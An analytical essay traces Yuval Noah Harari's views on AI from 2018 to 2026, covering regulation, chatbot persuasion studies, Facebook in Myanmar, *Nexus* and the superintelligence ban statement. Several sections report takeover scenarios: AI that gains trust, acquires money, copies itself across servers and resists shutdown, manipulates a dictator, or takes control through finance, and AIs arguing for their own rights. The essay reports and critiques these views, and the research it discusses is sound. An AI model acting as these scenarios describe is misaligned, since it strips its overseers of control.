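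Harari also expected AI to influence people without forming intimate relationships with them. People might come to treat a single AI adviser as an oracle and stop searching for information, reading newspapers or looking at advertisements. He thought the whole advertising industry might collapse "within a very short time", leaving whoever controlled the oracles extremely powerful.

### Medicines, viruses and labels

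The New York Times essay compares AI companies with drug companies, which cannot sell a new medicine without safety checks, and with biotech labs, which cannot release a new virus to impress their shareholders. It doesn't say who should do the checking, and *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* (Mollman, 2023) pointed out that it contained no specific ideas for regulation. A month later, Harari's Economist essay, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, called for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for new technology. His first rule would require an AI to disclose that it is an AI. *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history* (Bownds, 2023) quotes him as saying that if he can't tell whether he is talking to a human or an AI, "that's the end of democracy". At CogX he added that bots should have no freedom of speech, and that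 a tax on major AI investments should fund the institutions to regulate AI.

These proposals differ from the letter he had signed, which would have stopped the training of new models and left the existing ones on sale. In the Frontiers talk he wanted governments to ban the release of any more revolutionary AI tools until they were safe, but he did not want to stop all research: "You can research viruses without releasing them to the public." At CogX he again separated development from deployment. A ban on release suits his argument better, because a model that nobody outside the lab can talk to can't flood the public with stories. A pause in training makes more sense if the worry is losing control of the model itself.

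A member of the Frontiers audience asked how regulation could work at all, since building a nuclear reactor in a basement is very difficult but training an AI there is quite easy. A drug regulator works because few people can manufacture drugs, and the objection that AI lacks this limit has since gained force. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small open-source model changed minds as well as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial system, when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies.

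Pierre Lemieux, who answered the Economist essay on the free-market economics site Econlib, objected to having a regulator at all. He thought Harari was under a "tragic illusion" that the state would protect people from the robots, when it might unleash them on anyone who disobeyed. He preferred to leave AI free and spread it among individuals, companies and decentralised governments. Harari should have taken this objection seriously, because he had spent 2018 warning about what rulers could do with AI. An agency that approves products has less power than a ministry that owns them, but Harari didn't say how he would stop the agency from abusing its power. Lemieux also argued, wrongly, that artificial minds were unlikely to advance quickly because training costs rose faster than intelligence.

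A commenter on Lemieux's post, MarkW, made what may be the better objection. He wrote that political content has never been scarce, since millions of people produce it every day for free, but that attention is, and he couldn't see how a bot would get his.

### Two elections

Harari used the 2024 American presidential race as an example, asking his audience to imagine how it would be affected by tools that could mass-produce political manifestos, fake news stories and even holy scriptures for new cults. He mentioned QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers pored over anonymous online posts, and suggested that a future cult might revere texts no human had written.

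Political advertisers hardly used AI-generated ads in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times what advertisers spent in the 2024 cycle. That puts the 2024 total at no more than about $62,000, which is next to nothing in a presidential race. The figure is good evidence that political professionals were not yet relying on AI-made ads. But it counts only ads that somebody paid to promote, so it is weak evidence about other uses of AI, including the bots and fake stories that worried Harari at least as much and cost almost nothing to post.

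By the midterms, the professionals had changed their minds. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) appeared in early October. Ten days later, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads. About 90 percent of them came from Republican-affiliated groups. Three years earlier, Harari had called disclosure the first regulation he would make, but *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Franz and Ridout blame a patchwork of state laws.

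Human campaigns commissioned these advertisements and paid to promote them. In that respect, the midterms look closer to his 2018 warning about whoever owned the AI than to a culture written by machines. They also show that the advertising industry hasn't collapsed. The New York Times essay's suggestion that humans might no longer be running the presidential race by 2028 can't be tested yet.

### Can a chatbot change your mind?

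Harari was most afraid of AI persuading people through conversation, because it can respond to them in a way an advertisement can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors tested this kind of persuasion on 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them on one of 707 issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

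Harari was right that conversation matters. Talking to a model shifted opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message from the same model, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But he seems to have been wrong that conversation works because the bot gets to know you. Giving the models information about the listener added less than half a point on average, and never more than one point. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction to be persuasive.

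When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't, so lying doesn't seem to be why GPT-4o persuaded people. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making a great many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments comparing AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat the canvassers at changing opinions and at raising real money for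 Save the Children. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed.

By 2026 AI had the mastery of language that Harari announced in 2023, at least for arguing by text with strangers. The result is still a long way from a curtain of illusions. When the researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. MarkW's question about attention also remains a good one, since Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors concede that a 14-minute political conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey like theirs. But they cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have begun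 using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

Neither study tests Harari's claim about intimacy. That would take months of conversation with the same companion, not a single chat with a stranger. People in the charity experiment did rate the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers, which gives his view some support. But earlier research cited in the 2026 paper found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Disclosure, his favourite rule, would tell people what they were talking to, which may be worthwhile in itself, but it probably wouldn't protect them from being persuaded.

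### From commentator to co-author

Until 2023, Harari had mostly described dangers and left the solutions to others. That year he signed demands addressed to AI labs, and he later joined AI researchers in writing policy proposals.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Science published on 20 May 2024, lists Harari seventh among its 25 authors. Most of the others are computer scientists. Daniel Kahneman, who had challenged Harari in their 2015 conversation, is also an author. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) presented the paper as a message to governments ahead of an international summit on AI safety.

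The paper covers manipulation and surveillance, but its main warning is that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which might win human trust, acquire money, copy themselves across the world's servers and resist attempts to stop them. The possible results include human extinction. Harari had played down this danger in 2018, when he wrote that AI would probably always obey its masters. The paper has 25 authors, so it is impossible to know which sentences he wrote, but he put his name to all of them. In a passage close to his own older view, the paper argues that AI will not need to plot for influence if people hand it over, and that companies and armies may have to do so because checking every decision would leave them behind their rivals.

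Bengio and colleagues ask big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want governments to set up fast-acting expert agencies, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and give outside auditors full access to the most powerful models. Strict rules would take effect automatically once AI reached certain levels of ability. Governments should also be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, or to halt it. Until the laws are complete, companies should say exactly what they will do if they find particular dangerous abilities in a model.

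The paper's version of the medicines analogy is the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, in which the developer has to show that a system's risks are acceptable. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already write them. In the Frontiers talk, Harari had placed the check at release, but the paper would give auditors access from the start of a model's development.

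## Nexus and the years since, 2024–2026

Harari published *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, in September 2024, four months after his paper with Bengio appeared in *Science*. In it he attacks what he calls the naive view of information, which he thinks is common in Silicon Valley. On this view information is truth, so the cure for lies is more information. Harari answers that information connects people and need not be true to do so. His example in Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, is the face of Jesus. Nobody knows what Jesus looked like, and the Bible doesn't describe his appearance, but the billions of portraits people have made of him have helped to unite billions of people for almost 2,000 years.

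Harari argues that more information doesn't bring more truth, because finding the truth takes effort and money. A historian of Rome has to learn Latin and Greek, dig up inscriptions and then work out whether Augustus was lying in them. Anybody can invent a story about Rome without doing any of this, and make it as simple and flattering as readers like. False stories therefore win an open competition unless universities, newspapers and courts do the work of finding the truth.

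A society also needs order, which Harari thinks usually matters more than truth. A physicist can't build an atom bomb without miners, engineers and farmers, and they all need an ideology that makes them work together. He points out that nuclear physicists in Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union took their orders from experts in theology or communism.

The book's remedy is the "self-correcting mechanism", a built-in way for an institution to find and fix its own errors. Examples include elections, courts and scientific review. Elections alone aren't enough, because a ruler who controls the courts and the media can hold an election every four years and win 90 percent of the vote.

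Harari's history is weakest where he ties democracy to technology. In an October 2024 interview with the podcaster Rich Roll (transcript in The Singju Post), he says that Rome could not have become a large democracy because millions of scattered people had no means of holding a conversation. Large democracies appeared only after the printed newspaper. This suggests that they need something like newspapers, but plenty of kings and dictators ruled countries that had them. This history doesn't show that social media is behind democracy's present troubles "to a large extent", as he told Roll. Newspapers also gave people far more information than they had ever had, much of it rubbish, and by his account they made large democracies possible. So the quantity of information can't be the whole problem, and a good deal depends on the institutions around it.

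### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main evidence that AI already has power of its own comes from Myanmar. By his account, an ethnic cleansing campaign there between 2016 and 2018 killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and expelled hundreds of thousands. He says Facebook was basically the internet in Myanmar. The company had given its algorithms the goal of increasing "engagement", which in practice meant keeping people on the site longer. By experimenting on users, the algorithms found that hatred, fear and greed hold attention best. They promoted conspiracy theories about the Rohingya, which Harari says nobody at headquarters could read because nobody there spoke Burmese.

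In a passage from *Nexus* that Monday Morning Memo reproduces, Harari contrasts the monk Wirathu, who preached against Muslims, with the abbot Vithuddha, who sheltered more than eight hundred of them and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. Harari writes that "the algorithms were the kingmakers" in the contest for attention between such men, and that they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes instead.

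Good evidence supports the claim that Facebook made things worse. Werdmuller quotes an Amnesty International report that found the company's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted content" inciting hatred of the Rohingya from as early as 2012. According to SuperSummary, the same words appear in *Nexus*. It is much harder to establish how much difference this made. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, describes calls for violence in officers' speeches, in Buddhist temples, on YouTube and in anonymous Bluetooth messages received in cafes. Algorithms don't rank sermons or Bluetooth messages. Soldiers, who act under orders, also did most of the killing and expelling. Kissane still considers Facebook special because it was on almost every phone, and Harari grants that the hatred was much older than the website. But "kingmakers" implies that the algorithms settled the outcome, which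 nobody has shown.

The other dispute is about who made the decision. *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, a newsletter from the company Electe, objects that outrage was only a means to revenue, a goal that people had set in a meeting. It says that calling the algorithm an agent "quietly absolves the agents who actually decide". Frenkel and Kang, two New York Times reporters, likewise connect the violence to Facebook's drive to expand into countries like Myanmar.

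Harari had told Roll that his point was "not to absolve the humans from responsibility". He said the companies' managers had not set out to spread hate. But when Roll pointed out that they now knew what their algorithms did and weren't backtracking, Harari agreed that they were "not doing nearly enough".

Facebook's managers chose the goal and hired too few moderators, but nobody at the company chose to reach that goal by spreading hatred of the Rohingya. Harari's argument depends on this second point. Roll compared the case to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips, which closely resembles the pi-calculating machine in *Homo Deus*. Myanmar is a small real example of the same problem, in which a harmless-looking goal led to terrible results without any consciousness or rebellion. The important difference is that Facebook, though negligent, was still in control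 and could have changed the goal or switched off the algorithm at any time.

### From tool to agent

In 2018 Harari called AI "a tool and a weapon unlike any other". At the CogX festival in September 2023, Fortune reported, he called it "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". A year later he told Noema that "it is not a tool. It's an agent." He argued that people decide what a printing press prints and which city an atom bomb destroys, but an AI can start to make such decisions itself, and eventually decide which new AIs to develop. He also began to read "AI" as "alien intelligence", because it isn't organic and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans.

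He gave Roll a test for telling an AI from an ordinary machine. A coffee machine that makes espresso when someone presses a button is not an AI. If the machine has watched its owner for weeks, predicts that she wants an espresso and makes one before she asks, it has made a decision. If it then offers her a new drink it has invented, called Bestpresso, it is really an AI. He gave more serious examples in *Yuval Noah Harari*, a July interview for El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026). A knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill somebody, but an AI-controlled drone could decide which building to crash into, and an AI weapon could invent another weapon.

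In his Philosophy Now review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Robinson objects that AI only simulates thought. This matters less than it may seem, because Harari has always separated intelligence from consciousness, and a bank's AI can refuse someone a loan whether or not it really thinks. To the book's moral, "never summon powers you cannot control," which comes from Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who can't stop an enchanted broom, Robinson replies that humanity has often set powerful forces in motion without intending all the consequences. That is true, but unintended consequences can be terrible, as they were for the Rohingya.

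A harder problem for Harari is that AI could be an agent and still "never rebel", in his 2018 phrase. A soldier makes decisions but mostly follows orders, and the drone that picks its own building may be doing exactly what its owner wants. *Nexus* doesn't predict a revolt in the near future. In the extract that CleanTechnica (2024) summarises, Harari grants that computers can't yet escape human control or destroy civilisation by themselves, and thinks a united humanity could build institutions to regulate them. He fears that people will hand over one decision after another to systems they can't understand, until electing a president is only a ceremony.

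### The dictator's new subordinate

The 2018 claim that AI favours tyranny reappears in the Noema interview as "one prominent hypothesis". Harari now objects that even if a dictatorship put all its information into one AI that could process it, the AI would still make mistakes, and there would be no independent courts or press to correct them. Henry Farrell had made much the same criticism of the Atlantic essay.

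He also thinks dictators should fear AI for their own sake. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, he says, but generals, governors, wives and cousins overthrew, murdered or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who adopts AI takes on a subordinate more powerful than any of these. It wouldn't need an army to take control, because power in a dictatorship is in one person's hands, and anything that controls that person controls the country. Harari thinks manipulating a paranoid autocrat would be "like stealing candy from a baby". Democracies are harder to capture this way because they make decisions in many places.

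An ambitious general wants the throne, but Harari doesn't explain why an AI would. His argument doesn't depend on ambition, though. An AI that recommends whom to arrest, and learns that its ruler rewards alarming reports, could end up directing his decisions without wanting anything. It's less clear that the warning will have any effect. Emperors knew that generals could overthrow them and kept appointing them, because they couldn't hold an empire without an army.

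### The "tiny cloud"

Harari told Roll that in 2016 AI had been a "tiny cloud on the horizon" that might arrive "in decades or even centuries". This matches only part of what he said at the time. He had expected *Homo sapiens* to last another century or two, and thought computers might need 500 years to become conscious, if they ever did. But his forecast for jobs ran to 2033, only 17 years ahead, and in 2017 he expected sensors that could read a person's emotions within five to ten years. He also described algorithms that were already recommending books and refusing loans. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who interviewed him in 2015, remembers him as more alarmed than he does. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), she writes that in that interview he "correctly diagnosed the threat Silicon Valley posed".

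His other admission is more convincing. The campaign against the Rohingya was under way when *Homo Deus* came out, and he told Roll that he "didn't pay attention to it either". Even in the 2018 Atlantic essay, he presented Facebook's mistranslated "Good morning!" as a story about state surveillance. In *Nexus* he focuses on the algorithm itself.

### Campaigning against superintelligence

By the time *Nexus* appeared, Harari had a staff of about 15 people who organised his affairs and promoted his ideas, according to Immerwahr, a historian who reviewed the book for The Atlantic. The Deccan Herald placed Harari among the "doomsayers", and contrasted them with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thought AI's abilities were overrated.

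A year later the two men signed the same document. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* names Harari among the signatories, along with Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement goes further than the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, but it covers only AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks.

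*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the institute's announcement, includes a comment in which Harari wrote that superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization", and that it would be better to build "controllable AI tools". The phrase "AI tools" is hard to reconcile with *Nexus*, where AI is by definition not a tool. He most likely thinks developers can choose how much to let a system decide, which is a more useful idea than his slogan. He still used the slogan in October 2026, when he told the Nerve's audience that AIs are "agents, not tools".

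In 2026 he concentrated on legal personhood. In *Homo Deus* he had speculated that an algorithm might own property as Toyota does, and in January he asked the leaders at Davos whether AIs should be recognised as persons. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that he also called raising children with AI "the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history". By August he wanted governments to ban AI personhood immediately. According to cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), his reason is that AI will get better at appearing to suffer and will argue for its own rights. Unlike animals, which can't influence the debate about their rights, an AI girlfriend could influence how a man votes on hers.

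He also continued to blame companies. The introduction to Mladina's August interview with him, *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), says he thinks people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. In November, Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review published *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), his conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the company's head of AI.

### Ten years, or two

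Harari's most specific recent forecast comes from an August 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. The interview was widely translated, and the translated coverage made his forecast more frightening. InoSMI's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), whose title means "AI will defeat us", says at the top that humanity could lose control as early as 2028. In the text below, Harari says that AI will get the upper hand in ten years if the race continues at this pace, that this is not inevitable, and that people are still in control in 2026. His remark about 2028 was also milder. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him as saying that by then "we could have crossed some critical thresholds".

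He was responding to Elon Musk, who had told Minton Beddoes that within ten years AI would far surpass people, create enormous abundance and probably escape human control. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), Harari considered two of the three predictions quite likely on current trends, that AI would surpass people and that it would take control. But he rejected Musk's fatalism. Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Harari* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people leading the AI revolution call it inevitable because this frees them from responsibility.

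Harari's scenario for an AI takeover starts with finance. AIs will invent instruments far more complicated than bonds and shares, and people will understand them about as well as cows understand the cheques and stocks that govern their lives. In the next crash, advisers will tell the president that the AI recommends doing X and that nobody knows why. Harari had predicted in 2020 that within a couple of decades nobody would understand finance, so his timeline has changed only slightly. The idea that money itself might disappear also appeared earlier, when he told the IMF (2024) that people may not need it if they can pay for goods and services with information.

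Minton Beddoes asked whether such a crash would destroy trust in the system, as the crisis of 2007 and 2008 had threatened to. Harari thought trust might instead move from people to AI. He cited cryptocurrency and the many people who distrust journalists but get their news from an algorithm. Neither example is strong. In InoSMI's translation, he calls cryptocurrency essentially money created by AI, but Bitcoin follows fixed rules and doesn't learn, so it isn't AI by his own coffee-machine test. People can also get their news from an algorithm without trusting it.

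In *HARARI’S 2030s*, the philosopher Žižek (2026) agrees with Harari that language is becoming an agent independent of humans, but thinks 2030 will be unrecognisable even to people who accept Harari's vision of it. By October, Harari sounded less sure of his dates. When asked at the Nerve's event how much time was left to act, he said "nobody has any idea".

### Chickens and humans

At the same event, the journalist Maria Ressa asked whether AI development should stop. Harari said no, because existing AI could do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. But he opposed the race to superintelligence because, he said, a less intelligent entity has never controlled a more intelligent one in history or evolution. Chickens don't control humans, and he expects the gap between humans and AI to be at least as big as the gap between chickens and humans.

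His own examples count against this. The nuclear physicists in *Nexus* take orders from theologians and party ideologues, who nobody thinks understand physics better. Harari could answer that physicists and theologians are equally intelligent in different ways, or that differences between people are tiny next to the one he has in mind. Either answer would leave him with only the comparison between species to support his claim.

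But *Sapiens* attributes human dominance to cooperation in huge numbers, not to individual ability, and Harari repeated this to Roll. If that's right, a superintelligence wouldn't gain control just by being cleverer than everyone else, any more than one clever person would take charge of a forest full of chimpanzees. Harari could repair the argument by pointing out that AIs can cooperate too, and he does expect millions or billions of AI agents. Whether people stay in control would then depend on whom the agents cooperate with and what people have connected them to.

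Chickens also didn't design humans, whereas people can choose an AI's goals, test it and decide whether to release it. But Facebook's engineers chose their algorithm's goal and still got a result they hadn't expected. So the lack of a precedent is a good reason to make developers show that they can control a superintelligence before they build one, which is roughly what the October 2025 statement calls for. The lack of a precedent can't prove that control is impossible, and if Harari thought it did, there would be little point in a ban that scientists could lift by agreeing that they had solved the problem.
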